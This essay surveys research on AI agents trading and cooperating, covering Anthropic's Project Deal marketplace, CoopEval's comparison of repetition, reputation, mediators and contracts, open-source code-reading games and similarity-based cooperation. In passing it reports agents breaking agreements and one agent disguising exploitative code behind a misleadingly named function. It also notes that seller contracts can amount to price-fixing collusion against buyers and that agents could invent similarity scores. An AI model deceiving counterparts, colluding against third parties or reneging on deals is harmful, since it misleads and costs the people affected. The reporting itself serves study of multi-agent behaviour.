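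In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026), the agents spent one week advertising items, making offers and closing deals on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting their owners. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The owners then met and exchanged the goods. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Agents can agree on a price for a trade that creates no surplus. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agent had correctly guessed his taste but had no information about what he owned and could not ask him.

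The 186 deals came from one of four markets that Anthropic ran in parallel with the same people. In Runs A and D, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In Runs B and C, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Run A was the real one, but participants learned this only after completing a survey about all four.

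### What a weaker agent costs

Because the same people offered the same goods in every run, Anthropic could compare what one item fetched with different agents. It estimated the following differences between having Opus and having Haiku:

| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
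| Chance that a listed item sells | 7 percentage points higher (could be chance) |

These differences are substantial, given that the median price was $12 and the average about $20. In the real run, participants sold and bought about 2.7 items each on average. At that rate, having Haiku instead of Opus would cost a person about $14 over the week, not counting missed deals. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

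Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is about twice the effect of the buyer's model shown in the table. The averages cover different items, so part of the gap probably comes from what the agents sold rather than how well they bargained. Anthropic acknowledges that even the estimates for identical items could be too high if Opus was better at finding keen buyers and sellers willing to accept low prices.

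The price differences only move money between owners. The two extra deals per person could have created new surplus, but the totals show no sign of it. Run A produced 186 of the 782 deals across the four markets, and the other three markets, two of which included Haiku agents, averaged 199. If weaker agents had caused many deals to fail, we would expect fewer deals in the markets with Haiku agents. Opus agents may have made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made with the same people.

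Instructions had much less effect than the choice of model. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, aggressive instructions made no significant difference to sale prices or to the chance of a sale. O'Neill's agents gained from such instructions, but they were competing for a single prize, whereas Anthropic's agents were trading with their owners' colleagues. At least one owner had asked for friendly bargaining because he wanted his co-workers to think he was nice.

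### The owners who didn't notice

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference was not significant.

Participants also ranked their results in the four markets without knowing which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The sample is too small to rule out that participants noticed a small difference. Customers in an ordinary market have even less chance of noticing one, because they see only what their own agent achieved, while these participants could compare four results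 side by side.

This matters for selection because owners can replace a weak agent only if they know it is weak. If they judged by satisfaction, many of Anthropic's participants would have kept Haiku even though it cost them money. Firms that track prices across thousands of deals could spot a difference of $2 or $3 much more easily, so they might switch to better agents long before individuals do.

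Project Deal doesn't test whether agents learn to cooperate over repeated interaction. The market lasted a week, and its four runs took place at the same time, so no agent could use one run's experience in another. Repeat dealings were probably rare even within a run, since the 69 agents could form 2,346 pairs but made only 186 deals in the real market. The agents also couldn't break a deal, because their owners exchanged the goods in person. A Haiku agent that sold the bike too cheaply never sold another one to the same buyer, so the experiment can't show whether it would have held out for a higher price the next time.

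## Repetition compared with reputation, mediators and contracts

Few agents in Project Deal met the same partner twice, so a threat to treat someone worse next time would have had little effect. Repetition can't support cooperation in such a market, but other arrangements might. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with reputation, mediators and contracts, using the same models and games for each.

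### Four games and six models

The games include the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, and a public goods game in which three players each contribute one unit or keep it. The pool grows by half and is split equally, so each unit contributed returns only half a unit to the player who gave it.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both charge 5, each earns 5, but either could earn 6 by charging 4 instead. The same incentive to undercut exists at 4 and at 3, so the only equilibrium is for both to charge 2.

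In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business, and the partner decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests more and the partner shares, each gets 10. If the partner keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. An investor who expects this doesn't invest more, and both end up with 4.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. In a single round with no mechanism, all of them except GPT-4o defected almost every time in all four games. Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning defected just as consistently as the rest of this group, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had suspected that reasoning makes models free-ride. Even GPT-4o contributed only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

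With repetition, the same players stay together and see their last three rounds. With reputation, each agent gets new, randomly chosen co-players every round and sees a record of those co-players' recent matches. Tewolde and colleagues tried a basic and an extended version of this record. The extended version also showed the earlier matches of agents the co-player had met, and of agents those agents had met.

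### A mediator and a contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma

A mediator is a program that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone can read in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Player A then faces these payoffs:

| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
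| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating always earns A at least as much as any other choice, and it earns A more if B also delegates. Two players who delegate get 2 points each, even if they play only one round. The mediator's exact rule matters because if it also cooperated for a player who delegated alone, B could defect and earn 3 points at A's expense.

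A contract attaches payments to moves. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now earns one point more by cooperating, whatever B does. Without the contract, A gained one point by defecting, so any payment larger than one point would make cooperating the better choice for A. The payments only move points between the players, and the contract applies only if everyone signs.

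The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent made a proposal, and then every agent voted for the proposals it approved of. The proposal with the most approvals took effect, though a contract also had to be signed.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation in theory. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, such as mutual defection, a mediator or a contract lets them reach that outcome in an equilibrium whose threats are credible at every stage. Repetition and extended reputation also allow this if the continuation probability is high enough. The result for basic reputation is weaker, because players might not want to carry out the threats when the time came.

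However, the theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. A gains nothing by signing a contract if B rejects every contract, or by delegating to a mediator if B always defects. Defection by everyone in every round therefore remains an equilibrium under each mechanism, and theory alone can't predict which equilibrium language models will reach.

### How much cooperation each mechanism produced

The researchers had every model play with every other model and averaged the payoffs. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

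| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Basic reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Extended reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

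Contracts had the highest average score, and their advantage over repetition comes from the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Repetition did best in the trust game and may be as good as a contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When Tewolde and colleagues changed the continuation probability or the number of visible rounds, repetition scored between 0.84 and 0.86 in all four alternative settings.

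Weak incentives don't explain why repetition worked poorly in those two games. By the same arithmetic as for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat of permanent defection can sustain full cooperation at a continuation probability of 0.25 in the Traveler's Dilemma, 0.5 in the public goods game and about 0.63 in the trust game. The experiment used 0.8, which is above all three thresholds. Repetition worked best in the game with the highest threshold and poorly in the game with the lowest.

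GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, even though they had been told that more rounds were likely. To cooperate, a model has to identify a cooperative plan and predict that the other players will follow it. This may be harder with four prices to choose from or with two co-players instead of one.

A signed contract removes most of this difficulty, because an agent doesn't need to predict what the others will do if the contract makes cooperation its best choice regardless. The group also needs only one good proposal. The models' contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did, in 94% of cases in the public goods game and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

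Mediators require one more correct decision, because each agent still has to delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which option was best but then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". It scored only 0.24 with mediators, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored more than 0.85.

Contracts can also divide the gains very unequally, because agents can write payments of any size into them. In the public goods game, the group as a whole did well with contracts, but Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1.04 it earned without any mechanism. Qwen and both versions of Gemini averaged between 1.6 and 1.8, more than the 1.5 they would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude's result varied so much between runs that a few lopsided contracts may explain its low average.

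### Changing partners

In every game, cooperation fell when the agents changed partners each round. Only strangers can then punish a defector, and a punishment looks like any other defection to the next agent that reads the record.

Suppose ten agents change partners every round and refuse to cooperate with anyone whose record shows a defection. Nine of them start by cooperating and one always defects. In round 2, the defector's new partner sees the record and defects. That partner now has a defection on its record, so its partner in round 3 defects against it and gets a bad record too. The number of agents with a bad record can double every round, and could reach all ten by the end of round 5.

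With the extended record, agents can excuse a defection against a known defector, which Claude's strategies in the donor game failed to do. If all agents follow this rule, a bad record never spreads beyond the original defector. The theorem's proof for extended reputation relies on such a rule.

The models seem not to have used the extra information this way, since they scored lower on average with the extended record than with the basic one. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the information, or its presentation as a history within a history, did more harm than good. But the evidence of harm is weak. Nearly two-thirds of the difference comes from the trust game, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the researchers tried five combinations of settings, both kinds of record averaged 0.44. The results do show that the longer record gave no reliable benefit.

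A simpler record might work better than a long list of moves. Short public comments, like those in Zhu and colleagues' donor game, may be easier to act on, although the games and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

The models defected in 80% to 100% of cases against co-players that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with co-players that had just cooperated than with those that had no record yet. Only first-round co-players have no record, so cooperation must have fallen after the first round.

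This decline may explain why basic reputation scored 0.54 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.7 but only 0.32 with a probability of 0.9, even though expecting more rounds should encourage cooperation. Later rounds count for less in the score, to reflect the chance that the match would have ended by then. The first round therefore makes up about 30% of the score at 0.7 and about 10% at 0.9. If cooperation falls after the first round, the score will be higher at 0.7 even if the models behave identically in both conditions.

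The models sometimes mentioned reciprocity in their written reasoning when they had a fixed partner, but not when partners changed. With changing partners, 58% of their explanations mentioned uncertainty about what the others intended.

### Selection among models that don't learn

Tewolde and colleagues then used the payoffs to simulate selection with replicator dynamics, starting with equal shares of all six models. Cooperation rose to almost the maximum under three mechanisms:

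| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The researchers left out reputation because its changing partners don't produce a fixed payoff for each combination of models, which the simulation needs.

No model learned anything during this process, because the simulation reused the payoffs from finished matches and changed only each model's share of the population.

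The public goods game with repetition shows how large this effect can be. The average score rose from 0.33 to 0.99. Against the final population, Claude and both versions of Gemini would earn almost the full 1.5 points, while GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen would earn about 1.2 to 1.3. Claude and the Gemini models could evidently cooperate with each other from the start, but in an equal mix of the six models, only one in eight groups of three consists entirely of them, and selection made such groups common.

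Companies could produce a similar rise by dropping agents that earn less. Without a mechanism, however, the same process removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated.

Selection can also reverse a ranking. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff when all models were equally common, but the second-lowest at the end. A model may do well early by exploiting certain partners, then do worse as those partners become rare.

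### Small games and free enforcement

The experiment included more than 50,000 decisions but only three runs for each combination of models, game and mechanism, so the averages are much more reliable than the result for any particular pairing. The ranking of the mechanisms is also uncertain where their averages are close. For example, repetition and mediators differ by 0.11 on average, while repetition's score ranges from 0.33 to 0.89 across games.

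All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and other experiments have found large changes between model generations. The games were also very simple, since the agents knew every payoff, chose from at most four moves and could not talk freely. Writing a contract that covers every possible move is much harder for a year of deliveries than for a game with four possible outcomes.

A more basic limitation is that the software enforced every agreement. The mediator always followed its published rule, and the program collected every payment that a contract required. In Vending-Bench Arena, where nobody enforced agreements, agents repeatedly broke them. A real contract requires someone who can observe what each side did and make whoever broke it pay. This is fairly easy for a late delivery, but difficult for careless work or a misleading message.

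Repetition requires much less than contracts or mediators, because the agents only have to remember what happened and recognise each other. The comparison between 0.59 for repetition and 0.80 for contracts leaves out the cost of courts, monitoring and trusted intermediaries, so repetition may still be the better choice when these are expensive or unavailable.

The scores also leave out effects on third parties. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the cooperative outcome is for two sellers to charge 5 instead of 2. If buyers pay these prices, a contract that penalises the cheaper seller is a price-fixing agreement, and its score of 0.71 measures how well the sellers collude. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can harm others, but they include this game in their averages like any other.

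### Programs that read each other

An agent can also make a credible promise by showing its code. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that chooses its moves, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Suppose a program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1 point instead of 2. Both players submitting the original program is therefore an equilibrium, even without future rounds or outside enforcement.

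This program is fragile, since one extra space in the code would end cooperation. A more practical agent has to understand what unfamiliar code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with a co-player that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they replaced all names with meaningless text.

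They then had agents running on Kimi-K2, an open model from 2025, write programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. Each pair of agents met ten times. Before each meeting, each agent saw the other's previous program and the earlier results, then wrote a new program. The programs played the game for a fixed number of steps and could read each other's current code as they played. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to use deception where it helped.

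Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first meeting and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and more like tit-for-tat. More than 90% of the later programs showed some response to the opponent's previous one, so the agents were still adapting in context. But much of the cooperation may have come from ordinary reciprocity over ten rounds, which doesn't require reading any code. A single-round game would better test what transparency adds.

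Deceptive agents did not clearly outperform their opponents, but one of them shows that visible code can be written to mislead. In the Coin Game, it planned to simulate the opponent's next move and exploit it, and to include a function called "naive_greedy_move" so that the program would look like a simple rule. The test of code reading replaced names with nonsense but did not use names chosen to mislead.

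Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated selection among the three types of agent and found that transparency did not guarantee that cooperation would spread. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an entirely cooperative population and an entirely deceptive one were both stable, so the starting mix determined which type survived.

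### Telling agents that they are alike

Many agents run on the same few models, and two similar agents might cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested this in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own (for example, 70%), and that both agents were still trying to maximise their own points.

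Let b be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, and suppose that it otherwise defects. A player who cooperates then expects

2b + 0(1 − b) = 2b

points, while two players who both defect get 1 each. Cooperating looks better when b is above 1/2. A player who starts from mutual cooperation and considers defecting reaches the same threshold, since defecting would earn b + 3(1 − b), which is less than 2 when b is above 1/2. With this reasoning, mutual defection stops being an equilibrium once the agents are similar enough, which doesn't happen under any mechanism in *CoopEval*.

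Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, a player should consider only the effects of its choice. A's choice does not affect B's, so A still gains a point by defecting. Under evidential decision theory, a player should also consider what its choice reveals about the other player's, so A should cooperate if B is similar enough.

The nine models split in a similar way. When similarity was not mentioned, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated more as the stated similarity rose, and always cooperated at 100%. Most of the increase came between 60% and 80%, somewhat above the theoretical threshold. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason in the causal way. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven of ten trials,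 but stopped cooperating as similarity approached 100%.

The models that responded to similarity also responded sensibly to the payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of a co-player's cooperation by 3 points, the theoretical similarity threshold for cooperation fell from 50% to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10% to 30%.

They were much less careful about where the score came from. The researchers told five models that the score was based on a particular test, such as moral dilemmas, personality questions or random dice rolls. Agreement on dice rolls is no evidence of how another agent makes decisions, but Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, except when they reached 100%.

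Kundu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' answers actually were and gave the models these scores before they played. On the scale from 0 to 1, payoffs averaged 0.73 when the score came from moral dilemmas and 0.43 when it came from decision theory puzzles, which seem more relevant. The average was 0.02 when the score came from very difficult exam questions, which the models often answered differently. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers to these exam questions and the accompanying explanations, they considered themselves much more alike, and the average rose to 0.62.

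The paper ranks the best versions of this method level with contracts, but it seems to compare scores from the Prisoner's Dilemma with *CoopEval* averages over four games, some of them much harder. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, the best version scored 0.80, compared with 0.77 for repetition in the main experiment, 0.83 for mediators and 0.84 for contracts. The two studies used different models, so these gaps are too small to rank the methods.

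A similarity score protects an agent only if the other agent interprets it the same way. If Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini both learn that they are 90% similar, Gemini will probably cooperate and GPT-5.4 mini will defect, which gives GPT-5.4 mini 3 points and Gemini none. A dishonest agent could also invent a high score, a risk that Kundu and colleagues acknowledge. In a repeated game, Gemini would see the defection after one round and could stop cooperating, but in a single-round game it can't respond.
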